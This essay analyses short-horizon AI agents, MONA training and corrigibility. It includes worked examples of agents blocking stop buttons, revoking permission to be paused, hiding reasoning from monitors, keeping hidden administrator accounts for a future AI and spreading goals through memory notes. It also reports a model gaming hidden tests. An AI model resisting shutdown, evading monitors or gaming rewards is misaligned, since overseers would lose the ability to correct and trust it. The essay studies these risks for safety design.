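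The problem has since become more serious. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that exploits now tend to take more steps, and that researchers have no solution that holds up as models quickly become more capable. In one case from June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models hack more often.

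Under MONA, training would reinforce a submission like that only if the overseer rated it highly before learning what it revealed. This is the kind of multi-step hack MONA targets, so the case for testing MONA is stronger than it was in 2025. But models also write expected answers directly into their programs, which takes only one step.

Some developers still train with long horizons and look for other defences. *T1* (2026), named after an agent and unrelated to $T = 1$, describes training for long command-line tasks. A single final reward reinforces every earlier action, without discounting or separate rewards for individual steps. The main defence against reward hacking is to screen tasks before training begins and reject those an agent could game.

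Another option keeps the long horizon but changes how training combines the scores for each step. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), one study found that when a model scores each step, adding up later scores was a primary cause of reward hacking, and that using the lowest later score instead greatly reduced it. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, four more steps at 0.9 would raise the total from 2.0 to 5.6 but leave the minimum at 0.2. Unlike MONA, using the minimum still lets later scores reinforce earlier actions.

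Research on reward hacking over many steps is still at an early stage. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a different remedy and leaves multi-turn training to future work.

### From reward hacking to shutdown

The MONA experiments measured reward hacking. They didn't test whether an agent would stop when asked, accept changed instructions partway through a task or keep a stop signal working, so they provide no direct evidence that MONA makes an agent corrigible.

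Camera Dropbox comes closest to testing interruption, because the camera ends the episode and an agent that blocks it keeps running. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera, and MONA did not. But MONA's approval was based on a policy that already left the camera alone. The result shows that one-step training can teach an agent to leave a stopping mechanism alone when the overseer's approval favours doing so. A real overseer would first need to recognise that the agent should leave it alone.

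With $T = 1$, the reward for finishing the job likewise doesn't reinforce any earlier decision by the migrating agent to disable the stop signal. But Ngo's objection still applies if the overseer rates actions only by how likely they are to finish the job.

MONA alone doesn't train an agent to obey stop requests or repair the stop signal, so the overseer would also have to reward both, as with other short-sighted agents.

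The loan experiment bears more directly on monitoring. Ordinary training produced summaries that hid the real basis for a decision from the monitor, and MONA avoided this with the same rewards. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that developers who include a monitor's score in the reward shouldn't train over the full horizon unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning.

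## How long-range behaviour can return

An agent that starts with a short span of concern, $H$, can still end up acting for the distant future if it tries to control its later choices or cooperates with itself at other steps. Developers can also accidentally select far-sighted agents, and a model can pick up long-term aims from its training or from notes saved in an earlier session.

### Preferences that shift with time

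Many people would rather have \$110 in 31 days than \$100 in 30 days. Thirty days later, the same people would rather take the \$100 immediately than wait a day for the \$110. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, call such preferences time-inconsistent because the plan changes only because time has passed. They credit Robert Strotz with showing in 1955 that if a reward's weight depends only on how far off it is, a constant discount factor is the only rule that avoids these reversals.

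Lattimore and Hutter extend this to agents whose weights change with age. Such an agent is consistent exactly when its weights at each later step equal its original weights multiplied by a single number. With a constant discount factor, the weights on all remaining steps are multiplied by $1/\gamma$ every time the agent takes a step, so their proportions stay the same. An agent with a moving window is not consistent. With a window of two steps, at step one it gives steps two and three weights of 1 and 0, but at step two it gives both a weight of 1.

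In one worst-case example, an agent can collect a reward once, at any step. The reward is $1/2$ at step one, $2/3$ at two, $3/4$ at three and so on. An agent with a two-step window always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, it collects at step three, where the reward discounted to step one is $0.81 \times 0.75 \approx 0.61$, slightly more than at step two or four.

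The stop-button agent had the same kind of inconsistency. It earned a reward of 1 per step, could block a scheduled stop for a penalty of 3, and counted only rewards and penalties from the next six steps. Five steps before the stop, it preferred to leave the button alone, but two steps before, it preferred to block it.

An agent that can predict its own choices will foresee this. At $d = 5$, leaving the button alone throughout would earn 5. If its later self blocks, the agent runs for all six steps in its window but incurs the penalty, which leaves 3. It would therefore give up as much as 2 now for a lock on the button. The table is for an agent that blocks at $d = 2$ if there is no lock.

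| Steps until the stop, $d$ | Reward if nobody ever blocks | Reward if the later self blocks | Most it would pay for a lock |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

At $d = 8$, the penalty is still outside the window, so the agent is indifferent. If an engineer offers to lock the button between seven and four steps before the stop, the agent will prefer to help. By $d = 2$, it would give up reward to keep the button unlocked.

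The agent's foresight helps the engineer here, but it can also work against correction. Suppose the engineer wants to pause the agent for two steps to move it to a faster server, where it will earn 3 per step instead of 1. The agent plans over a six-step window and can refuse the pause when it is due. Four steps beforehand, the window contains four working steps and two idle ones, so the agent would earn 4 with the pause and 6 without it. When the pause is due, the window contains two idle steps and four fast ones, so the agent will accept because it would earn 12 with the pause and 6 without it.

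The agent at the earlier step would accept a loss of up to 2 to prevent this. It could, for example, revoke the engineer's permission to pause it, so that its later self has nothing to accept. It does this for the sake of six steps, but the engineer may remain unable to pause it for much longer than that.

An agent that can't lock in a plan may act early instead. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game. In one example, the first player's best plan is worth 9 to it, but the second player would abandon that plan and leave the first with 5. So the first player takes an immediate reward worth 8. Similarly, an agent carrying out a migration might expect its later self to spoil a plan, and so rush into an irreversible step that the engineer would have liked to discuss first.

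The simplest remedy is to avoid moving windows. An agent with $H = 1$ never gives anything up to bind its later self, because the benefit would come too late to count. A constant discount factor also works, as does a fixed end date. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) uses a fixed end date for this reason, but the designer then has to know in advance how long the agent should run.

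An agent with a long planning window can also be nearly consistent. Lattimore and Hutter prove that when the weights change only slightly, the agent loses little value by the standards of its first plan. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a cutoff after fifty steps, the ignored steps carry only about half a percent of the total weight. But this result doesn't limit the harm to an engineer if the agent locks something.

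Some moving-window agents won't try to bind themselves. Holtman's agent plans as if the world will end after $N$ steps and as if it will follow its current policy until then. It doesn't foresee that its policy will change, so it has no reason to prevent the change, although it may still block a stop at the last moment.

### Cooperation between time steps

An agent with $H = 1$ may still act for the future if it thinks its choice reveals something about the past. *Open Problems with Myopia*, by Xu and Hubinger, illustrates this with a game. In each episode, an agent can refrain from pressing a button or press it, which earns the agent a reward of 1 now but takes 10 from the agent in the next episode. Refraining represents deception, because a deceptive agent also gives up reward now for more later. The designers therefore want an agent that always presses.

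A simple short-sighted agent presses, because pressing adds 1 to its present reward whatever the previous agent did. But if every agent presses, each one after the first gets $1 - 10 = -9$, instead of the 0 each would get if they all refrained.

Suppose the agent knows that the previous agent reasoned the same way. It might conclude that if it presses, its predecessor almost certainly pressed too, and if it refrains, its predecessor refrained. On this view, which is called superrational reasoning, refraining is better by 9. The agent still cares only about its own episode, and it doesn't believe that its choice causes anything in the past.

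The match between the two agents doesn't have to be perfect. If pressing raises the probability that the predecessor pressed by $q$, the agent expects to gain 1 and lose $10q$ by pressing, so it refrains once $q$ exceeds 10%.

Resisting a stop can work in the same way. Suppose the migrating agent does one job a day and cares only about that day's reward. Disabling the stop signal reduces its reward by 1 today and increases tomorrow's agent's expected reward by 20. A superrational agent may disable the signal because doing so is evidence that yesterday's agent did the same, which would leave today's agent 19 better off. But if it can see that the signal still works, its choice is no longer evidence about what yesterday's agent did. To disable the signal then, it would have to follow something like updateless decision theory, which chooses the policy that looked best before the agent knew its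 situation.

The first agent in a series has no predecessor to benefit from. *Non-myopia stories*, a collection of arguments about how short-sighted AI might become far-sighted, points out that this first agent might cooperate anyway if it thinks an earlier agent may have existed.

Uncertainty about which step the agent occupies can have a similar effect without superrationality. In a second version of the button game, pressing takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know its own step might be one of them. If it gives that possibility a probability of $p$, pressing is worth

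$$1 - 10p$$

so it refrains when $p$ is above 10%. An agent that can't tell whether it is in training or in real use might likewise behave well in training because it might already be in a situation where it benefits from having done so.

Xu and Hubinger give another example with two players, Alice and Bob. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and $-1$ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other earns $-1$. If there is a 50% chance that their actions are swapped before rewards are calculated, each player's expected reward when only one defects is $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0.5$. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, with an expected reward of 1 rather than 0.5 if the other cooperates, and 0.5 rather than $-1$ if the other defects.

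One proposed remedy is to give the agent what Xu and Hubinger call a "dumb decision theory", under which it never cooperates with copies of itself on these grounds and never considers which step it is at. Causal decision theory meets most of these requirements, but an agent using it may have a reason to switch to a theory that does better in such games. A related attempt, LCDT, treats the agent's own later decisions as fixed. A commenter doubted that designers could control an agent's beliefs about its situation so precisely, and thought that doing so might be about as hard as aligning the agent.

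A more practical answer is that ordinary one-step training works against cooperation that lowers the present reward, as *Non-myopia stories* argues. In the button game, pressing earns 1 more than refraining whatever the predecessor did, so training that compares the two with the predecessor's action held fixed reinforces pressing. Training doesn't prevent cooperation after it has stopped, or when cooperation happens to raise the training reward. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* adds that the protection may also fail if developers select whole policies instead of reinforcing single actions.

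A short-sighted agent can also act for the long term as part of a trade. In *Non-myopia stories*, someone offers a stamp-collecting AI stamps today if it can guarantee payment tomorrow. The AI cares only about today's stamps, but it may arrange tomorrow's payment to get them. Similarly, someone might give the migrating agent a higher rating today if it schedules a script for next month. An overseer can forbid such deals but has to notice them first.

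### Selection by an outer loop

Developers who select among agents can reward long-range effects even if no agent looks ahead. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* with population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, an outer loop copies the best-performing 20% over the worst 20%, then randomly changes settings such as how fast each learner updates.

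In one test, an agent plays against its own previous action. Its reward at each step is as follows.

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defected | $-0.5$ | $-1$ |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the present step and costs 1 in the next. An agent that always defects settles at $-0.5$ per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the agents with $\gamma = 0$, so the intended behaviour was to defect. An agent that mostly cooperated failed the test because it gave up present reward for later reward.

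Agents without an outer loop almost always learned to defect. With an outer loop and a large population, they often cooperated more than they defected, even though the rewards and discount factor were the same. Larger populations were more likely to contain a learner that cooperated unusually often, and shorter intervals gave the outer loop more chances to copy it.

The outer loop scored each learner only on its reward at the last step of the interval. Cooperation appeared even when the interval was a single step, so the outer loop can't have worked only by adding up delayed rewards. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it also exploited a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago, which puts it in the better row of the table.

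They tested the two explanations separately. An outer loop that maximised total reward over the interval produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. To test the correlation alone, they used Q-learning with $\gamma = 0$ and no outer loop. The agent tended to repeat its previous action, so it learned about defecting mostly when it had just defected, and about cooperating mostly when it had just cooperated. In 10 of 30 runs it ended up cooperating most of the time.

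The Q-learning result depended on a contrived start, in which the researchers gave the agent a made-up memory of a defection that had earned $-0.5$ and set its previous action to cooperation. Without this start, the agent always learned to defect. Still, those ten runs show that a learner can give up present reward for later reward even if its training horizon $T$ is 1 and nobody selects between agents.

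Another test used a program that predicts two random numbers, both centred on zero. The best immediate guess for each is zero, but guessing above 0.5 for one number makes the other perfectly predictable at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and, if the other number normally has a variance of 1, removes an expected squared error of 1 later. Predictors trained without an outer loop guessed zero, while those trained with one often sacrificed accuracy now to make the next prediction easier.

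Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. A small neural network learned to predict their clicks. With an outer loop, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed sooner. A recommender can become more accurate by getting better at predicting its users or by making them more predictable, and the outer loop rewarded both.

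The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so it doesn't show how much real recommenders change their users. The outer loop increased drift only when the learners were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate learners caused less drift when trained with the outer loop than without it.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates then leaves the benefit to whichever learner takes its place, so the outer loop no longer favours cooperating learners. This reduced cooperation in the game to near its usual level, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time with ten learners and an interval of one step. It also stopped the Q-learning agents from cooperating most of the time.

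On the simulated news site, context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the drift with an outer loop, and without one it mainly made learning harder. The copies of the site developed different audiences, so behaviour that suited one copy could be wrong for another. A developer who rotated migrating agents between companies might have the same problem, since each agent would arrive in the middle of an unfamiliar job.

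Some researchers now apply this kind of selection to language models, as in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026). *Non-myopia stories* notes that engineers do something similar by hand whenever they adjust a training method and keep the version that works best, though this selection may be too weak to matter.

A company could make the same mistake with its migrating agents. Suppose it runs 100 of them, and five happen to disable the stop signal. Each agent is assigned ten migrations, with a 20% chance of a stop signal during each one. The five that disable the signal finish all ten. About 11% of the other 95 also finish all ten, because $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$, so about ten other agents match the five. If the company replaces the 20 agents that finished the fewest migrations with copies of the 20 that finished the most, the number that disable the signal rises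 from five to ten. After another round it reaches about 20.

None of these agents has to take the future into account. Further one-step training would discourage agents from disabling the signal, because doing so still carries a penalty of 1, but that may not be enough if the company selects often. A better remedy is to change what the company selects for. It could count only the jobs that the engineer didn't stop, and discard any agent that tampers with its signal.

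### Goals that reach beyond the episode

A training episode is a stretch of work that developers score as a unit. A model may learn a goal that extends past the episode, even though nothing after the episode affected its training. Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* that this becomes more likely if developers train models to pursue long-term goals, whether through long episodes or short ones that reward long-range thinking.

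Developers have good commercial reasons to train AIs to pursue long-term goals, since a company may want an AI that maximises next year's profit. Carlsmith points out that safety training can also encourage such goals. Developers want a model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. They may teach this using single conversations, but they want the model to care about harm that happens long after each conversation ends.

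*Non-myopia stories* gives several other reasons why a model might learn a distant goal. Training may favour simple goals, and "collect stamps" is simpler than "collect stamps until 11:59 tonight". A language model might also imitate a person with long-term plans. If asked how a particular executive would run a business, it may reproduce that person's long-range aims along with their style.

Hubinger gives another argument. Suppose an agent is rewarded for every stamp it collects in a day but has learned to want only blue ones. It could collect ten stamps, or concentrate on finding four blue ones. An agent that cares only about today collects the four and gets a lower reward. An agent that cares about blue stamps in the long run might collect the ten to keep training from changing its goal, then look for blue stamps later. Training on daily rewards could therefore favour the far-sighted agent.

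Training could also fix the problem by making the agent want all stamps, so the argument depends on far-sightedness being an easier change than a better goal. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI safely even if it has bad goals, gives a reason to doubt this in *Fitness-Seekers*. A model with a distant aim has to work out that pleasing its grader serves that aim. If this reasoning never changes what the model does during training, it may fade and leave a model that simply seeks reward. Such a model is one kind of fitness-seeker, Redwood's term for models that aim to do well in training or to be selected for use.

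Even a model that wants reward only for its current episode may have a long horizon, depending on what it takes the episode to be. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which may include work from several separate conversations. If the migrating agent expects a separate reward for each command, it has little to gain from the rest of the job. If it expects one reward for its whole period of use, it may have a reason to prevent a shutdown months away.

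Redwood Research suggests using MONA to produce models that optimise only for the score on each action. It also warns that repeatedly removing models that visibly misbehave can favour models with longer horizons, because a short-horizon model may take a reward openly, regardless of whether it is caught later, while a long-horizon model may behave well until it is deployed.

Carlsmith responds to the pressure for long-range goals by arguing that a short-sighted model can still contribute to a long-range project. In one example, someone wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. Like an approval-directed agent, the AI proposes one step at a time and optimises only for the person's immediate rating, but its steps can lead towards the billion.

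Short-horizon replanning works only if people can judge the steps and developers can control how far ahead the model plans. Carlsmith acknowledges that both conditions may fail, and that someone could easily turn such a model into a long-range planner.

### Plans kept in notes

Replanning discards the agent's current plan, but the agent may have saved a copy. Long jobs often involve more text than a model can take in at once, so agents write notes and read them later. Suppose one session of the migrating agent writes, "Keep the extra administrator account until after the switchover, and don't mention it in reports." The next session may not know why. If it has learned to follow its notes, it will carry out the plan one command at a time, even with $k = 1$ and $H = 1$.

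Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that long-range goals could spread between copies of a model. One copy might acquire such a goal by chance, because someone gave it a very ambitious task, or because it had covered up a mistake and then needed to hide the cover-up. It could then pass the goal to other copies through memory files, messages or shared code. A copy with a long-range goal has a reason to recruit others, while a copy that wants only its current reward has little reason to spread that preference.

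The first step can be rare. If each session has a 0.1% chance of writing a harmful plan into a shared memory, the chance that at least one of 1,000 sessions does so is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

Later sessions may not follow the plan. Redwood Research calls its analysis speculative, but gives one example of an odd trait spreading through public text. For a time, xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X.

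Engineers can do more about a goal stored in notes than one stored in a model's weights, because they can read the notes, delete instructions that nobody approved, and start each subtask with only the facts it needs. Redwood Research recommends limiting channels that people can't read and checking for changes in the model's aims throughout its use. It also suggests tests in which an attacker controls only a small share of an agent's actions and tries to spread a bad goal to the rest. None of this works well if a harmful plan looks like an ordinary fact, such as "the backup account is required for the switchover".

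### Rewards from a distant future

In *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (February 2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research also raised the possibility that someone could influence a reward-seeking model without ever contacting it. Whoever holds power later, whether people or an AI, could look through old records and reward any model that had helped them, which would take few resources. A model that expects such a reward might act against its developers today.

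For instance, the migrating agent might leave a hidden account open for a future AI that it expects to take control. The two don't need to have an agreement, as long as the agent can guess what the future AI would want and believes that the AI will reward it.

Some forms of remote influence work only on models that care about reward beyond the current episode. *secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability* lists this as one of the conditions, along with a detailed understanding of the world and an ability to work out who might control the reward. A model that cares only about its current episode wouldn't act for a reward that arrives years later.

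A simulation would remove that protection. *Fitness-Seekers* mentions a possibility that Carlsmith also discussed, in which a short-sighted model suspects that a future AI is simulating its present situation and will reward it immediately for helping. Suppose obeying the engineer earns a reward of 1 if the situation is real and nothing in a simulation, while helping the future AI earns 10 in a simulation and nothing otherwise. If the model assigns probability $p$ to being in a simulation, it obeys only if $1 - p$ is greater than $10p$, so $p$ must be below about 9%. As in the second button game, the model cares only about its present reward but doesn't know where it is.

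Training may limit this too, since a model that gives up reward from its developers to please an imaginary party will usually score worse. But as *secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability* notes, training has nothing to correct when a model can act on a distant incentive without losing immediate reward. One example would be a hidden account that no grader checks for.

The model also has to believe the promise. Many possible future parties might want opposite things, and the model has no reason to favour one it doesn't expect to win. Redwood Research therefore suggests that developers make their own continued control look likely, and reliably give models the easily provided rewards they want as long as they appear to cooperate.

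It also proposes training copies of a model in identical-looking situations with reward functions written by different people, then using only the copy that the developers rewarded. This is meant to teach the model that only the developers' incentives count.

Whether a model is likely to resist correction depends on why it wants reward. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* says that the case for expecting resistance during training is strongest when a model pleases its overseers now to accomplish something else later. A model that wants only its current reward has no such reason to resist. Redwood Research adds that such a model might even report another copy's misbehaviour if reporting earned it a reward, because it gains nothing from the other copy's success.

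## What short horizons cost in performance

A company is unlikely to use a short-horizon agent if a long-horizon one does the work much better. How much a short horizon reduces performance depends on whether the designer shortens the time between replans or how far ahead the agent values results. An agent that replans at every step uses more computation and may keep switching plans, but it still aims to finish the whole job. An agent that optimizes only for the present step may never begin work that pays off later.

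### How often to replan

Frequent replanning helps when plans go out of date quickly. *PilotRL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, to plan a whole task, take one step and then rewrite the rest of the plan. The paper then varied how often the model rewrote its plan on BabyAI, a set of tasks in a simulated grid world.

| Plan rewritten | Tasks completed | Average number of steps |
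|---|---:|---:|
| Every step | 68.2% | 15.8 |
| Every 2 steps | 62.6% | 18.2 |
| Every 5 steps | 53.3% | 24.5 |

Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to outdated plans. The comparison probably makes constant replanning look slightly better than it is, because the model was trained with an update at every step.

These agents replanned at every step, but each new plan ran to the end of the task. Lu and colleagues also compared full plans with ReAct, a common method in which the agent reasons only about its next action. Without extra training, Llama averaged 47.3 points with full plans and 41.7 with ReAct across six sets of tasks. Both methods let the agent reconsider after every step ($k = 1$), so looking further ahead helped even when the agent replanned equally often.

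An agent can also replan too often. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2026) tested a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on Crafter, a Minecraft-like game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and tries to survive. In every setting, the model chose one action at a time but wrote a new plan only at fixed intervals. Each score is an average over 100 games.

| Plan written | Score | Tokens per game |
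|---|---:|---:|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step scored barely better than never planning and used nearly 70 times as many tokens. In a second test, the agent had to find a target in a network while seeing only the connections near it. Agents that planned at every step were the most likely to go straight back to the place they had just left. Paglieri and colleagues think each new plan tended to undo the last. The best planning interval varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, did best on the network search with little or no planning.

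Telling models to plan only when necessary didn't work well, because they tended to plan either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained the 8B version of Llama, first on recorded games with plans at varied intervals and then with reinforcement learning. The resulting agent decided when to plan and scored 0.387 with about 1,700 tokens per game. The much larger model scored slightly lower at its best interval and used almost seven times as many tokens. A version of the 8B model trained the same way without plans scored 0.298.

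The researchers also tried penalising the agent for the length of its plans. It then wrote fewer and shorter plans, with little effect on its score. The researchers suspect it had learned to plan without writing anything down. Writing less saves tokens but leaves an overseer less to read.

Another way to save tokens is to replan only when something fails. Otani and colleagues had their full-horizon agent replan only if a lookup returned no valid result. They compared it with their single-step agent on about 3,000 questions that required database lookups or searches, using four models and running each test three times.

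Agents that made full plans and agents that planned one step at a time were about equally accurate overall, but the single-step agents typically used two to three times as many input tokens. On one set of questions, GPT-5-mini answered 90.1% correctly with full plans and 91.2% one step at a time, using 21,000 and 97,000 input tokens per question respectively. However, Gemini 3 Flash scored 15 percentage points higher with full plans on one set of questions, and Qwen3 scored 10 points lower with them on another.

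When Otani and colleagues made the tools less forgiving, the single-step agent had no consistent advantage, even though it reads every result before choosing its next action. With a weaker search tool, single-step Gemini repeated an identical call at least once on 67% of multi-part questions, compared with 14% for the full-horizon version. The researchers suspect that having to write a complete new plan makes a model more likely to change its approach instead of repeating itself.

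Replanning on failure works only if failures are visible. In the database migration, copying dates in the wrong format produces no error, so an agent that replans only after an error would copy all twenty batches incorrectly. Otani and colleagues also limit their conclusion to well-defined tasks and think single-step planning may still be better for exploration.

### Planning on assumptions

A long plan often depends on facts that the agent hasn't checked. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao et al., 2026) compared cautious agents, which planned only as far as their observations allowed, with committed agents, which guessed the missing facts and planned all the way to the goal. In one game, the agent had to reach a coin in a nine-room building without a floor plan. In another, it had to move a household object between rooms. The committed agents replanned when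 the game rejected an action, for example because there was no door where they expected one.

Both kinds of agent succeeded about equally often. The cautious agents generally made far fewer failed attempts but needed more calls to the model. The committed agents saved few calls when they had no useful information about the building, because most of their guesses were wrong. When they received statistics about it, for example that one room lies west of another 83% of the time, they used about 40% fewer calls than the cautious agents.

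Even good statistics make a long plan fragile. If a plan relies on four independent assumptions that are each 83% likely, the chance that all four hold is

$$0.83^4 \approx 47\%$$

Huang and colleagues found that models treated such statistics almost as facts. The statistics were also unusually reliable, because the researchers calculated them from the same buildings they used in the test. The cautious agents never received them, so part of the 40% saving may come from better information rather than from committing to a longer plan.

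In these games a rejected action changed nothing, so after a failure the agent only had to try again. Huang and colleagues recommend committing when the agent has reliable information and can easily undo mistakes, and being cautious when mistakes are serious or permanent. If the migrating agent wrongly assumes that last night's backup succeeded, for example, its plan may delete the only good copy of the data. Starting with a committed plan and becoming cautious after a set number of failures worked fairly well as a compromise.

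### Why the results differ

A simple calculation shows how these studies could reach different conclusions. Suppose there is a 5% chance after each step that the current plan goes out of date, and every step taken on an outdated plan is wasted. Writing a new plan uses tokens, causes delay and may produce a worse plan. The table gives the total loss per step from outdated plans and replanning, measured in wasted steps.

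| Plan rewritten | If a new plan costs 0.4 steps | If a new plan costs 0.04 steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every step | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Every 4 steps | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Every 16 steps | 0.33 | 0.30 |

An intermediate replanning interval is best when planning carries a large penalty or is unreliable, as in Crafter. When the penalty is small and planning is reliable, the agent should replan at every step. This fits Lu and colleagues' agent, which was specially trained to write and follow plans. An agent that can immediately detect when its plan is out of date can replan only then. Even with the larger planning penalty, the average penalty is then just $0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.02$ per step after the first plan. Otani and colleagues' databases came close to allowing this, because they didn't change during the task and usually reported a failed lookup.

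A changing environment raises the 5%, and irreversible actions make each wasted step more damaging. Both are reasons for robots to commit to fewer steps at a time. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude in *Multimodal Embodied Agents* that designers can fix fewer choices in advance in physical settings.

If the harness checks for messages between steps, an engineer can stop or redirect an agent without making it replan constantly, because it needs a new plan only when a correction arrives.

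All of these agents were trying to complete the whole task. The studies varied $k$, and some also varied how far each plan reached, but none shortened the span of concern, $H$. They therefore don't show how much performance an agent would lose by being made myopic.

### When a shorter span of concern performs better

An agent that predicts the future badly can get better results by giving less weight to future rewards. Suppose the migrating agent can copy the next table directly for a reward of 6, or spend a step reorganising the data, which earns nothing now but 10 at the next step if it works. The engineer scores the agent with a discount factor of 0.9.

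If reorganising really works half the time, it is worth $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, so the agent should copy. But if the agent has tried reorganising only twice, there is a 25% chance that it worked both times, in which case the agent would value it at 9 and wrongly choose it. An agent that plans with $\gamma = 0.5$ never values reorganising at more than 5, so it always copies. However, if reorganising really works 90% of the time, it is worth 8.1, and the short-sighted agent loses 2.1 by copying, no matter how much data it has.

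Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, prove a general version of this trade-off. The designer judges the agent with one discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, but the agent may plan with a smaller one, $\gamma$. It knows the rewards and estimates how the world works from $m$ observations of each action in each state. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its loss compared with the best policy is at most

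$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

The left-hand term is the error from ignoring later rewards, and it disappears when $\gamma = \gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The right-hand term is the error from an inaccurate model. It shrinks as the agent collects more data but grows quickly with $\gamma$, because a far-sighted agent relies on its model for more steps. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that are optimal under at least one possible set of transition probabilities, given the rewards.

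Suppose there are ten states and two actions, the largest reward is 1, $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.05$. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible policies, and for simplicity we use that number for both $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The left-hand term is $0.4/(0.1 \times 0.5) = 8$ at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 0 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The table gives the limit on the total loss.

| Observations of each action in each state | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
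|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 8.7 | 16.5 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| 100,000 | 8.1 | 1.7 |

The shorter horizon has the better guarantee below about 3,900 observations, and the longer one does above that. These limits are very loose. No policy can lose more than 10 in this example, so a limit of 16.5 guarantees nothing, and the agent with the better guarantee may not perform better.

Jiang and colleagues found the effect with much less data. They generated random worlds with ten states and two actions, set $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ to 0.99, and gave the agent between 2 and 20 observations of each action in each state. The agent did best with an intermediate discount factor, and the best discount factor rose with the amount of data.

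They also prove that more policies could be optimal when the horizon is longer. At $\gamma = 0$, if no two actions tie for the highest immediate reward, only one policy can be optimal, regardless of how the world works. The accuracy of the agent's world model therefore doesn't affect its actions, and an overseer who knows the rewards can predict every one of them. With $\gamma$ close to 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies in the example could be optimal, unless the agent can earn the highest reward in every state.

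This benefit of a short horizon fades as agents get better at predicting the world, so a developer who shortened an agent's horizon to improve its results will want to lengthen it again once the agent has a better model. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019), an agent learns how inaccurate its model is around each state and adjusts its planning horizon to match. Even with an accurate model, a short horizon may reduce performance only slightly in some tasks. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, identifies features of a task's rewards and state transitions that limit the loss.

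### Work that pays off later

A short span of concern hurts performance most when an agent has to do early work that is rewarded only later. Suppose the migrating agent has 50 steps and earns 1 for each batch it copies. If it copies one batch per step, it earns 50. If it instead spends the first 10 steps writing a tool that copies four batches per step, it earns 160 over the other 40 steps.

An agent with $H = 1$ compares 1 for copying with 0 for working on the tool, so it never starts the tool and earns 110 less. A slightly longer span doesn't help. An agent with a moving window of $H$ steps expects $H$ from copying and $4(H-10)$ from writing the tool first, so it writes the tool only if

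$$4(H-10) > H$$

which requires $H$ to be at least 14. At $H = 13$ it expects 13 from copying and 12 from writing the tool. It makes the same comparison at later steps, so it keeps putting off the tool and still earns only 50.

A window of 14 steps gives the agent a stronger reason to resist a stop. The agent earns 4 per step once it has the tool. If a stop is due after one more step, it expects to earn 4 if it leaves the button alone and $56 - c$ if it blocks the stop, where $c$ is the cost of blocking. Blocking is therefore worthwhile unless $c$ is at least 52, which is what the agent earns in 13 steps. In the earlier stop-button example, where the agent earned 1 per step and blocking cost 3, the longest safe window was 4 steps.

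An overseer can avoid this conflict by supplying the foresight. If the engineer gives a rating above 1 to each step spent on the tool, even an agent with $H = 1$ will write it. This works only if the engineer sees that the tool is worth writing. An engineer who expects it to speed up copying by only 20% would predict a total of $40 \times 1.2 = 48$, approve of copying instead, and lose the same 110. MONA has the same drawback when an overseer can't recognise a good strategy in advance.

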